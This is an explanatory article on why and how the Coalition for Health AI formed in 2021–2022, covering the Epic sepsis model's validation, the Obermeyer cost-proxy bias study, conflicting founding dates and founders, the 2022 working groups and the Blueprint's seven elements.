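# The founding of the Coalition for Health AI in 2021 and its first working groups

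## Why did hospitals and technology companies want shared standards for clinical AI in 2021?

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) began in late 2021 as an informal group of US health systems, universities and technology companies, together with MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government. Its members wanted common criteria for judging AI used in patient care. They published their first recommendations, the Blueprint, in April 2023. CHAI later became a nonprofit.

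Clinical AI here means software that uses statistical or machine-learning models to inform the diagnosis, prediction or treatment of disease. A typical tool takes data from a patient's electronic health record, such as lab results and vital signs, and calculates a score. When the score passes a threshold, the tool alerts a nurse or doctor. In 2021, hospitals either built or bought such models and ran them on their own patients' data. McCall's *Building Better Guardrails for Algorithmic Medicine* quotes Michael Pencina, the director of Duke AI Health and a co-founder of CHAI, who called this a "Wild West" period in which hospitals ran their systems "sometimes with little oversight".

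The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed only some clinical AI tools, because not all clinical software counts as a medical device, which is what its authority covers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the rules in *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2022). High-risk devices generally needed approval, which required reasonable assurance that they were safe and effective. For a moderate-risk device, a company could seek clearance by showing that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA proposed a framework for machine-learning software in April 2019 but had issued no regulations by September 2022.

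Hospitals could infer less from FDA approval than they might have assumed. *A proposal for developing a platform that evaluates algorithmic equity and accuracy* (Cerrato, Halamka and Pencina, 2022) summarised an analysis by Wu and colleagues of 130 AI devices that the FDA had approved. The evidence for 126 of them came only from retrospective studies, which run a model on old records instead of following new patients. The companies reported no evaluation at more than one site for 93 of the devices, and only 17 came with any discussion of a demographic subgroup. Testing at several sites matters because risk factors can differ between hospitals. In one example from the paper, researchers modelled the risk of *Clostridium difficile*, a common hospital infection, at two institutions and found quite different lists of the ten strongest risk factors.

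GAO found that machine-learning tools for diagnosis had not spread very widely by then. The best-documented failures in everyday care instead involved risk scores that ran in the background across large parts of the US health system.

### The sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs, and doctors often struggle to recognise it early enough to treat it well. Epic Systems, which supplied record software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, sold a model meant to give early warning of sepsis. Epic had built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals had switched the model on.

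In June 2021, a University of Michigan team published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The researchers compared the model's scores with whether patients developed sepsis, using 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The team found an AUC of 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

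Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. At the alert threshold Michigan used, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. It therefore caught roughly 840 cases and missed about 1,700, while raising some 6,100 false alarms. Only 12% of alerts were correct, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model also added little to what clinicians were already doing, as it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

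In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons why the two sets of figures differed so much. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and billing practice varies between hospitals. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained that way predicts the sepsis that doctors recognise, at the time they recognise it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that federal agencies apply, and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted.

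Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong; the two sides had defined the condition differently. This is probably the detail of the dispute that best supports the case for shared standards, because both numbers could be correct and a hospital comparing products in 2021 had no agreed definition to hold a vendor to.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) later ran the original model silently alongside its successor at four health systems. The original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 depending on the site. These results are a reason to judge the product less harshly than one hospital's result suggested, but they strengthen the case for testing a tool wherever it is used.

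### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

Cerrato and his co-authors drew on an older case from 2019, in which the software did what its developers had built it to do and still produced a biased result. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a commercial tool that health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They are expensive, so health systems want to offer them to the patients who need them most.

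The problem arose because insurance data record the cost of a patient's care but not the patient's need for it. An algorithm learns by predicting some quantity in past data, so the developers trained this one to predict how much a patient's care would cost, on the reasonable-sounding assumption that sicker patients cost more.

Suppose two hypothetical patients have the same three chronic diseases and are equally ill. The first sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year. The second has trouble getting appointments, or distrusts doctors after bad experiences, and costs $7,000. A model that predicts cost well will rank the second patient below the first. In the United States, Black patients are more often in the second position, because they have less access to care and health systems spend less on them at the same level of illness. The model can therefore rank Black patients too low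 even if race is not one of its inputs.

Obermeyer's team could measure the effect because, unusually, it had the algorithm's inputs and scores as well as patients' later health. The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The test was one of calibration. If *R* is the risk score and *Y* the outcome that matters, an unbiased score satisfies

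*E*[*Y* | *R*, White] = *E*[*Y* | *R*, Black],

which means that patients with the same score should on average have the same outcome, whatever their race. A score can pass this test when *Y* is cost and fail it when *Y* is illness. This one failed it for illness. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and at that cut-off Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average against 3.8 for White patients. (Patients above the 55th percentile went to their primary care doctor for a decision.)

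The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group receiving extra help would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A reader who looks only at average spending could miss this. Black patients in the sample cost more per year than White patients, $8,442 against $7,540, but they were also considerably sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2. A crude division gives about $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. The gap appears only when comparing equally ill patients, and a buyer would not think to make that comparison without knowing that the score predicted cost. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to around 200 million Americans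 a year.

### Models for COVID-19

A third body of evidence came from the pandemic and concerned research more than everyday care. The Coalition for Health AI's *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI Implementation Guidance and Assurance for Healthcare* (2023) cites two reviews. One assessed 415 published models meant to diagnose COVID-19 or predict patients' risk from chest X-rays and CT scans. According to the Blueprint, none was fit for its intended purpose. The other, a "living" review updated as new studies appear, covered 232 models for diagnosis or prognosis, all of which had a high or unclear risk of bias.

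Unlike in the cost case, "bias" in the second review means flaws in how a study chose its patients or analysed its data, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. "Unclear" means that reviewers could not tell from the study whether it had such flaws. The two figures show that published accuracy was, on its own, a poor reason to trust a tool. They don't show how many patients faulty models harmed, since a published model may never have been installed.

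### Many guidelines and no agreement

Plenty of guidance on health AI already existed. Brian Anderson of MITRE, another co-founder, recalled in Healthcare Innovation's *MITRE’s Brian Anderson, M.D., Explains Coalition’s AI Blueprint* (2023) that people kept asking him and his colleagues for best practices in developing and maintaining health AI. He said a quick survey found more than 130 published standards but no consensus on shared principles. He gave that rough count in an interview, without a list to support it, but the Blueprint alone names well over a dozen such documents.

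| Guideline | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI | Plans for clinical trials of AI tools | Tools that never go through a trial |
| CONSORT-AI | Reports of completed trials | The same, and performance after the trial ends |
| TRIPOD | Published studies of prediction models | Whether a model works at a particular hospital |
| DECIDE-AI | Reports of a tool's early use by clinicians | Long-term monitoring |
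| Model Cards | A developer's short description of any machine-learning model | Criteria specific to patient care |

Most of these are reporting guidelines, which list what researchers should disclose. Researchers can disclose everything on the list and still be describing a bad model. The guidelines do not set an acceptable rate of false alarms or specify which definition of sepsis to use. The two trial guidelines also applied to very little of what hospitals were running. A literature search by Cerrato and colleagues had found only five randomised trials of machine learning in patient care, plus nine other prospective studies. The Coalition for Health AI concluded that few guides offered a rounded assessment for the health systems and end users who had to decide whether to adopt a tool.

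The lack of shared standards was also a commercial problem for companies and for hospitals with their own products. John Halamka, the president of Mayo Clinic Platform and a third co-founder, said in Health Data Management's *Mayo’s John Halamka on boosting confidence in AI to expand application* that AI had "a credibility problem". Halamka and Cerrato (2022) wrote in *Changing the Future of Health Care with the Right AI Validating Tools* that worries about bias and poor performance had made many people more cautious about using algorithms in care. GAO heard from people outside the coalition that medical providers hesitated to adopt tools without proof that they worked in real and varied settings, and that developers had trouble getting good data for such tests and might not want to pay for them. Industry officials added that a company has little reason to commission a study that could make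 its product look bad. A common test would ease that problem, since a firm that took it would not be the only one risking a bad result. This account of the companies' motives is partly inference, because most of the explanations came from the founders, and mostly after CHAI had formed.

### A public label and an internal committee

Before the coalition existed, Halamka, Pencina and Mayo Clinic Platform analyst Cerrato proposed a platform to evaluate algorithms for equity and accuracy, and identified three ways to build it. They submitted the proposal to *BMJ Health & Care Informatics* on 31 May 2021, three weeks before the Michigan sepsis study came out, and the journal published it in April 2022.

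The first option was a label like the one on packaged food. It would list where an algorithm's training data came from, who the patients were, what type of model the developers used and how they had tested it. The article includes a sample label for a fictitious product that helps radiologists interpret abdominal CT scans. The sample lists training data from 55,000 inpatients at one academic medical centre, 60% of them non-Hispanic White and 13% Black or African-American, and has entries for performance, bias checks and FDA status. The second option was a service modelled on *Consumer Reports*, the American magazine that tests and compares household goods. Health systems would pool data so that evaluators could run competing models side by side. The third option combined the two. All three would involve several testing laboratories and separate certifying bodies that would rely on the laboratories'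 results.

A label's "primary outcome" entry would have alerted a careful buyer to the cost proxy, provided that the developer filled it in plainly. In the sample label, that line was only a placeholder. A label would have helped less with the sepsis alert, because it could have honestly reported Epic's own AUC. Only a test on other patients, using an independent definition of sepsis, revealed the difference from Epic's figure. The paper called this kind of scrutiny of data "a bare minimum standard". It also warned that a model can be equally accurate for every group and still lead to unequal care, depending on how a hospital uses its output to allocate treatment.

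Duke had meanwhile set up its own Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Oversight Committee to oversee the algorithmic tools that Duke Health developed or used. Pencina co-chaired it with Eric Poon, the health system's chief health information officer. Poon told McCall that the committee involved specialists in AI, the relevant branch of medicine, IT and regulation from the earliest stages of a model's development, and that a tool was supposed to show an effect on patient care.

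Unlike a label, the committee could look at how a model performed on Duke's own patients and ask what the staff would do with an alert. It was also part of the organisation that its decisions would affect. But its work covered only one health system. If every hospital followed the example, each would need its own panel of experts, and a vendor might face different questions at each one. The platform that Pencina proposed with Halamka and Cerrato would let many hospitals use the same evaluation, though each would still have to check the tool on its own patients. Both schemes also needed an agreed list of what to check, which did not yet exist.

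## Who founded CHAI, and when?

Halamka set out to write such a list with two people he already knew. He had drafted the platform proposal with Pencina and worked with Anderson in coalitions that MITRE and Mayo Clinic ran during the pandemic. In June 2023 Anderson told Healthcare Innovation that the three of them "got together about a year and a half ago", which would be around December 2021. According to a later profile of Anderson, *The government can't ensure artificial intelligence is safe* (2025), Anderson started the effort by asking Halamka, his mentor, to help gather academics and technology companies to write guidelines for AI in medicine.

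The group had no legal form at first. In the 2024 NIH Collaboratory podcast *Public-Private Partnerships in the Trustworthy Health AI Ecosystem*, Anderson called it "a coalition of the willing" that started with eight people. Pencina said in the same podcast that Duke's oversight committee had been "a big impetus" because Duke wanted to share how it governed algorithms. Each founder tends to start the story with his own institution. A Becker's Hospital Review article that quotes Halamka credits Mayo Clinic with forming the coalition.

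### The earlier MITRE and Mayo Clinic coalitions

In 2020 Anderson led the COVID-19 Healthcare Coalition, in which technology firms, drug companies and health systems collected and distributed donated plasma for patients with severe COVID-19. He also helped build VCI, the vaccination credential initiative, whose members developed a digital card with a scannable code that proves the holder's vaccination. In *Advancing Public Health*, an article for MITRE, Schiavone counted more than 900 participating organisations and reported that 200 million vaccinated people in the United States had access to the card. She did not report how many used it. Microsoft, Amazon and Mayo Clinic belonged to both coalitions.

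Anderson and Halamka therefore had contacts at companies that normally competed with each other. Anderson told Orrick's *The Download* (2025) that the pandemic work led the group to ask whether it could do something similar "in a different space", and it settled on AI. MITRE contributed experience in getting rivals to cooperate and its standing with federal agencies. Anderson said the law required MITRE to avoid "commercial entanglements". Mayo Clinic contributed medical expertise and direct experience of the problem. Halamka told Health Data Management that his Platform had produced about 60 algorithms of its own by early 2022.

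A less famous joint project was perhaps a closer model for CHAI. From 2018, MITRE and Mayo worked on cancer data with partners including Epic and the American Society of Clinical Oncology. One result was mCODE, a minimal set of data elements that MITRE developed so that hospitals would record cancer in the same way. Shared standards for clinical AI would also require many organisations to agree on a technical list. But it is easier to agree on the fields in a cancer record than on how many false sepsis alarms a ward should tolerate, and mCODE did not require companies to judge one another's products.

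### December 2021 or March 2022?

CHAI has given several dates for its own start. Its progress update of October 2022, which its website now misdates to October 2023, said that it had launched "this spring". CHAI gave spring 2022 again when it announced the Blueprint in April 2023, and Health IT Analytics' *Coalition for Health AI Releases Blueprint for Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* specified March 2022. In June 2024, however, *Coalition for Health AI Releases Draft Framework for Responsible Healthcare AI*, a trade article drawn from CHAI's own announcement, put the launch in December 2021. That October, *A community of nearly 3000 organizations and growing. But who is CHAI?* (Anderson, 2024) again gave spring 2022. In January 2025, Anderson told Orrick that the founders had committed themselves to launching CHAI in March 2021.

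Most of these dates are consistent if the founders began meeting in late 2021 and announced the coalition in March 2022. This is an inference, because "launched" appears with both dates, but the announcement supports it. On 17 March 2022 the health news site STAT published *Health-related artificial intelligence needs rigorous evaluation and guardrails*, an essay by Halamka, Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins and Nigam Shah of Stanford. The summary under the headline, which also appears in Zona Medica's repost, described CHAI as "a new group" that had "identified three key steps" towards addressing concerns about accuracy, safety and bias. Later that year Duke AI Health's *Request for Comments* (2022) referred readers to the essay as an introduction to the coalition.

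CHAI's members had presumably met before the group introduced itself, since it already had a name and three agreed steps. By the time Health Data Management interviewed Halamka that spring, it also had a four-person steering committee, participants from several universities and companies, and a schedule of virtual meetings from May to July with an in-person meeting in August.

Health Data Management summarised the essay's three proposals:

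- Developers should label an algorithm with the data they used to build it, its usefulness and its limitations.
- Someone should keep testing and monitoring the algorithm's performance after its release.
- The field should develop best practices for clinical use, which would take account of the setting and the goals of care so that users could judge risks and adapt to local differences.

The label came directly from the 2021 platform proposal. Halamka was still promoting it on 7 January 2022, complaining in This Week in Health IT's *The Credibility of AI, the Future of the EHR* (2022) that a can of soup lists its salt and fat but an algorithm comes with no such information. Monitoring and local adaptation went further because they could catch local failures like the one seen with the sepsis alert. In this summary, none of the proposals sets a minimum level of performance or settles who should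 do the testing.

March 2021 is much harder to reconcile with the rest. Anderson more or less repeated it to Health Affairs (2025) in March 2025, when he said that CHAI had started four years earlier, "in the middle of the pandemic". But STAT would hardly have called a year-old group "new", and Health Data Management also described it as "recently formed". The date also contradicts the account Anderson gave in 2023. He may have remembered the month of the public launch and attached the wrong year. Biographies that give only "2021", such as the Milken Institute's *Brian Anderson*, are compatible with either March or December.

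CHAI most likely started in late 2021, but the evidence is weak. It consists mainly of Anderson's rough recollection and a line in the coverage of a 2024 announcement. An earlier article that seems to confirm December probably confuses CHAI with another organisation.

### The Health AI Partnership and AI3C

*Guidelines for use of AI in healthcare are on track, says CHAI*, published by Healthcare IT News in October 2022, reported that CHAI had "convened in December". The Health AI Partnership, an initiative with some of the same members, did launch in December 2021. Duke Health, Mayo Clinic, UC Berkeley and the law firm DLA Piper presented it at an online conference, and Healthcare IT News covered the launch in Miliard's *Duke, Mayo Clinic, others launch innovative AI collaboration*.

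The two articles share a good deal of text. Miliard quoted the Partnership's mission statement, which warned of systemic bias, of vendors' claims that diverged from real performance, and of "little-to-no software best practice guidance". The October 2022 article contains the same sentence but attributes it to "the CHAI launch statement". It also says CHAI's researchers were preparing an online curriculum for health IT leaders, but that was the Partnership's plan, and CHAI's October update does not mention a curriculum. The stated purpose, to arm IT decision-makers with "academic research and vetted guidelines", also matches Miliard's description of the Partnership. Healthcare IT News evidently knew there were two groups, because the October article mentions the Partnership separately further down. Most likely, it took background from its own older story and attached it to the wrong coalition.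 The December date in the October article is therefore probably the Partnership's and should not count as evidence for CHAI's.

The mistake is understandable because Duke, Mayo and UC Berkeley took part in both projects, and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation helped fund both. But different people ran them. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Health AI Partnership* lists eleven project leaders, including Mark Sendak and Suresh Balu of Duke and David Vidal of Mayo, and none appears in CHAI's lists of founders. Sendak told Miliard that Duke and Mayo had been building the initiative for about 18 months.

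The Partnership's purpose was also narrower. Its researchers planned to interview staff at Duke, Mayo and seven other sites about how they bought, installed and maintained AI, and to turn the answers into free teaching material. Sendak wanted to stop "an inbound email from a sales rep" from getting a product adopted. CHAI planned to write criteria for both developers and hospitals. Anderson told Healthcare Innovation in 2023 that the two groups were collaborating, and that CHAI's work was more technical while the Partnership's was "a little bit higher level" and closer to particular uses.

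A third group, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Innovation Coalition (AI3C), appeared in January 2022. According to Health IT Analytics' *Industry Leaders Announce Artificial Intelligence Coalition*, it would offer "recommendations, tools, and best practices for AI in healthcare". The American Hospital Association's *AI Coalition Plans to Transform the Field Through Responsible Adoption* (2022) presented it as a response to the habit of developing best practices "on the fly". Of AI3C's ten members, only Duke and Microsoft were also among the ten that CHAI listed that October. Duke had therefore joined three coalitions with similar aims by the spring of 2022, when the field already had many competing standards.

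### The people

Lists of CHAI's founders differ. The table compares the steering committee that Health Data Management reported in spring 2022, the cofounders named in CHAI's October 2022 and April 2023 releases, Anderson's June 2023 account, and the Coalition for Health AI (2024) release announcing its first board.

| Person | Spring 2022 (steering committee) | October 2022 | April 2023 | June 2023 (Anderson) | March 2024 |
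|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Halamka, Mayo Clinic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brian Anderson, MITRE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Michael Pencina, Duke | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Board member" only |
| Nigam Shah, Stanford | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Suchi Saria, Johns Hopkins | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Eric Horvitz, Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Only Halamka and Anderson appear every time. The others' absences do not prove much, because an informal coalition has no founding document to sign, and the 2022 and 2023 releases use the title "cofounder" for people they quote but do not give a complete list.

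Halamka is an emergency physician. Before moving to Mayo Clinic, he spent 25 years in the Boston area, where he was chief information officer at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and Harvard Medical School. He co-wrote the STAT essay, sat on the steering committee, and publicly explained the coalition's purpose more than once. In *Healthcare AI Has to Earn Clinicians' Trust*, Halamka and Cerrato (2023) compared some AI products to the patent medicines of the early twentieth century and wrote that CHAI existed partly because of the number of tools that failed at their task or did harm.

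Pencina, a biostatistician, mainly contributed the experience of Duke's oversight committee, which had modelled its process on the FDA's evaluation of medical devices. He joked in the NIH Collaboratory podcast that Duke had been "playing mini FDA on the local level". Duke also supplied staff. According to McCall, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, who directed the committee's work, was also co-leading CHAI's efforts by January 2023. Pencina's absence from the 2022 steering committee is therefore surprising, although Health Data Management did list Duke among the other participants. The 2024 release did not call him a co-founder, but it listed him as secretary and treasurer of the board, so the omission may just be loose editing.

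Shah trained in medicine and became chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care and a professor of biomedical data science. His part in the public launch is better documented than Pencina's because he co-wrote the essay and sat on the steering committee. Even so, Anderson did not name him in 2023. When CHAI called him a co-founder in 2024, he argued that the group had to "look beyond just the AI models" to the care routines around them and the patients they were supposed to help.

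Anderson was MITRE's chief digital health physician. He had practised primary care in Massachusetts, partly at a clinic with few resources, and told Orrick that he burned out in part because of the hours he spent on electronic records. He then worked for athenahealth, a records company, where he led a division that launched an AI-based tool for clinical decisions, according to MITRE's *Brian Anderson, MD*. He was mainly CHAI's organiser. He recruited Halamka, invited federal officials to the meetings, and was named the coalition's first chief executive when it became a nonprofit in 2024.

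Saria's position resembles Shah's. She was a professor of AI at Johns Hopkins, had founded a company called Bayesian Health, co-wrote the essay and sat on the steering committee. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, has a medical degree and a doctorate. He had earlier co-founded the Partnership on AI, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Steering Group*. The Partnership helped CHAI hold its first workshop.

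That makes six people, two fewer than the eight Anderson remembered. He told Orrick that the original group included two technology companies, so one of the missing founders may have come from Google. However, no one from Google appears on any of these lists.

### The organisations

The list of organisations described as founders grew after CHAI was founded. Duke AI Health named three founding members in August 2022 and added that CHAI had "other academic and industry partners". In March 2024, the Coalition for Health AI (2024) announced 24 founding partners of the new nonprofit.

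| Date | Term used | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Founding members | Duke AI Health, Mayo Clinic, MITRE |
| October 2022 | Members | The same three, plus Change Healthcare, Google, Johns Hopkins University, Microsoft, Stanford Medicine, UC Berkeley and UC San Francisco |
| April 2023 | Founding members | The ten members of October 2022, plus the software company SAS |
| March 2024 | Founding partners | 20 nonprofit organisations, plus Amazon, CVS Health, Google and Microsoft |

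Google and Microsoft were involved early. Health Data Management counted both as participants in spring 2022, within a few months of the STAT essay. But they were first called "founding members" in the April 2023 release, and CHAI used the term inconsistently even after that. In slides from when it had more than 800 member organisations, CHAI listed only MITRE, the health systems and the universities as "founding members", and called Google, Microsoft, SAS and the health services company Optum "industry partners". It is probably fairest to say that people from MITRE, Mayo and a few universities started the coalition and that Google and Microsoft joined at or very near the beginning.

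Duke, Stanford and Johns Hopkins had all published their own guidelines before they joined the work, according to a passage of the Blueprint that Halamka and Cerrato quote. Agreeing on common criteria could mean that the three universities had to give up some of their own.

The founding partners of 2024 were organisations that had promised "expertise, alignment and resources" to the nonprofit, and had not necessarily attended the first meetings. They include seven of the eleven founding members of April 2023, if UC San Francisco counts as part of the University of California's health system. The other four are Change Healthcare, SAS, UC Berkeley and MITRE. MITRE had employed Anderson throughout and, as he acknowledged that month, had helped pay to set up CHAI. It had declined to run the coalition because of possible conflicts with its duty to the government.

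## What did the working groups of 2022 do, and what did they agree on?

The "working groups" of 2022 were meetings, mostly online, at which CHAI's experts discussed one theme at a time. After each meeting, CHAI published a paper, called a readout, that summarised the presentations and discussion. The public could comment through a form on CHAI's website. CHAI then combined the results in a draft Blueprint, took more comments, and released version 1.0 on 4 April 2023. Standing groups of 20 to 40 members came only in 2024, as Anderson explained to the NIH Collaboratory.

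The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation paid for the meetings, and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit in which companies, universities and civil society groups discuss responsible AI, helped convene them. Anderson told Healthcare Innovation in 2023 that CHAI had held "four or five roundtable sessions open to the public". But Duke AI Health described the participants in the first session as subject matter experts and offered everyone else a feedback form, so the public probably took part mainly in writing.

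### The meetings and the drafts

The Coalition for Health AI listed four readouts on its website. The last column of the table gives the part of the Blueprint that covers each theme.

| Readout | Meeting | Comments due (2022) | Place in the Blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, Equity, and Fairness | First meeting, over two days | 15 September, later 30 September | "Fair" |
| Testability, Usability, and Safety | Second meeting, in July | 14 October | "Useful" and "safe" |
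| Transparency | By early October | No date listed | "Accountable and transparent", "explainable and interpretable" |
| Reliability & Monitoring | By early October | No date listed | "Useful" |

The July date comes from Healthcare IT News. If CHAI numbered its meetings in order, the one on bias took place in July or earlier. That meeting led to a 15-page paper on designing for health equity from the start, measuring bias and fairness, and reducing the harm that biased data and models do to marginalised groups. By its progress update of 6 October 2022, CHAI had published all four readouts or was about to.

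Sources differ on how the experts met to discuss bias. Duke AI Health counted the session among the "virtual workgroup sessions". In its progress update, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) called it a "two-day convening" and credited the Partnership on AI with helping. McCall mentions that help only for a later hybrid meeting, and doesn't list bias among the themes of the virtual meetings. The hybrid meeting is more likely to have been the one CHAI had planned for mid-October to finalise its framework than the session on bias, since McCall writes that the virtual meetings "culminated" in it. If it took place then, CHAI had very little time to consider the comments on its second readout, which were due on 14 October.

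Federal agencies joined as observers, attending without being members. The FDA and the National Institutes of Health came first. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which sets rules for electronic health records, had become the third by the October update. Kennedy's article on the draft Blueprint, *Coalition for Health AI Unveils Draft Blueprint for Ethical AI Implementation*, names the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a fourth. By April 2023, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the main public insurance programmes, had brought the total to six. Their presence gave the work some standing but did not make the Blueprint government policy.

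The date of the draft is also uncertain. December 2022 is more likely than October, the month given in the Coalition for Health AI's *CHAI™ Unveils Blueprint for Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2023). On 6 October CHAI still had three observers and was promising recommendations "by year-end", while Kennedy's article on the draft names four observers. McCall, writing around January 2023, called the draft the coalition's most recent release and said that CHAI was still collecting comments. In its press release, the coalition may have confused the draft with the readouts, which were open for comment in October. After version 1.0 appeared, CHAI accepted another round of comments until 5 May 2023, according to Fox's *CHAI publishes its blueprint for AI in healthcare*.

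### From meeting themes to seven elements

The draft closely followed the themes of the meetings. Kennedy lists the draft's elements as bias, equity, fairness, testability, usability, safety, transparency, reliability and monitoring. Version 1.0 has seven elements: useful; safe; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; fair; secure and resilient; and privacy-enhanced.

The new arrangement came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for every industry. CHAI structured its elements to parallel NIST's definitions and added what they meant for health care. Six of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI match CHAI's, and CHAI expanded the seventh, "valid and reliable", into "useful". Security and privacy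 had no meeting of their own in 2022. They probably entered the Blueprint through NIST, and each takes up only a short passage.

NIST's framework also describes four functions that an organisation should carry out. For a sepsis alert, a hospital would *map* the setting and the possible harms, such as missed cases and needless alarms. It would *measure* how often they occur and *manage* them by giving staff time and money to the most serious. *Govern* covers the rules and responsibilities behind the other three. *Paving the Road to AI Excellency* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2023) states that CHAI used these four categories to explain its elements. This overstates their role, because the functions appear in a single introductory paragraph and the rest of the chapter goes through the elements one by one.

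### What makes a tool useful

CHAI gave the most space to usefulness. To be useful, a tool has to be valid, reliable, testable, usable and beneficial.

A tool is valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use, and reliable if it keeps working under stated conditions for a stated time. Suppose a hospital laboratory replaces an instrument, and the new one gives slightly higher readings for a substance that a risk model uses as an input. The risk scores will rise even though the patients are no sicker. The Coalition for Health AI listed changing lab instruments as one way a model's input data can shift. It also warned about software versions and about staff who still expect a tool to behave as its previous version did.

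Hospitals should therefore monitor a tool's inputs and outputs and how its users behave. They should also decide in advance what to do when something changes, since switching the tool off is only one option. CHAI also wanted central reporting. If a fault affects one patient at each of ten hospitals, each hospital may think its case is a coincidence, but someone who sees all ten reports is more likely to notice the pattern.

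Testability is the extent to which someone can check a tool against all the other criteria. CHAI treated testing as continuous, from conception to use on the ward. Usability is how effective, efficient and satisfying the tool is for the people who work with it. CHAI advised that non-urgent alerts should not interrupt staff, who can review them together at a suitable time. It also acknowledged that its criteria can conflict. For example, attaching an explanation to every result may make a tool harder to use.

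A tool is beneficial if it improves the intended outcomes and overall health enough to outweigh its harms. Even an accurate sepsis alert does little good if it mostly identifies patients whom doctors are already treating. The tool must be compared with care as it was before the tool arrived, though CHAI admitted that this baseline can be hard to define. CHAI called randomised trials the preferred standard for new treatments but doubted that they always suited algorithms, and suggested staged evaluations first.

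### Safety, transparency, security and privacy

CHAI's baseline for safety was that a model should not create worse outcomes than the status quo. It warned in particular about automation bias, in which a clinician accepts a computer's suggestion uncritically, and about using a proxy in place of the outcome that matters, as in the algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied.

Accountability meant that the people who build, install and maintain a tool should keep it open to audit, report harm and offer ways to correct mistakes. For transparency, CHAI wanted developers to disclose the data, the intended use and the design decisions. It also wanted robust external evaluation before a model reached patients, which is one of the Blueprint's firmer demands and would have applied to a product like Epic's. CHAI did not settle what to do when the data or the algorithm are trade secrets. For tools already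 in use, it listed exemption, a grace period, retirement and guardrails as options but did not choose among them.

The draft treated explainability as part of transparency. Version 1.0 moved it into a separate element, which distinguishes how a system works from what its output means. A doctor who understands the computing principles behind a model may still be unable to work out why a result looks wrong. Seeing why the model flagged one patient also may not teach a doctor when to trust it for the next.

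The last two elements are much less detailed. A secure system prevents unauthorised access, and a resilient one copes with unexpected events and fails safely if it must. On privacy, CHAI mostly referred readers to existing law, such as the US rules on protected health information.

### Fairness and the patient with too little data

CHAI defined bias as "disparate performance or outcomes for selected groups", such as those defined by race or ethnicity, where AI perpetuates or worsens the difference. Its goal was that an AI tool should not put any group at greater risk, "through action or inaction". It compared this goal with a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is no worse than an existing one.

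Following NIST, CHAI sorted biases into three families. Systemic biases can lie in a dataset, an organisation's practices or society. They include label bias, the technical name for the cost problem, and the failure to test a model on subgroups before using it. Computational and statistical biases often come from unrepresentative samples. Human-cognitive biases affect how people interpret a system's output. CHAI's remedies for all three were largely procedural: checks before, during and after training, more checks once the tool is in use, and a diverse team to oversee them. CHAI also wanted incentives to correct data when staff collect them, so that developers would not have to compensate for errors later.

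The Blueprint's most specific example is an American Samoan patient who is "algorithmically underserved" because the training data contain too few people like them. CHAI gave no figures, but suppose developers have the records of 100,000 patients, 40 of them American Samoan, and 5% of each group have the disease that the tool should detect. The records would include 5,000 cases overall, but only two among the American Samoan patients.

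If the tool catches 80% of all cases, the margin of error is about one percentage point. If it catches one of the two American Samoan cases, its estimated sensitivity for that group is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 99%. The developers therefore know almost nothing about how well it works for these patients. The overall result won't reveal a problem either, because missing both cases instead of catching both would change it by only 0.04 percentage points. The model has also had only two examples from which to learn anything specific to the group.

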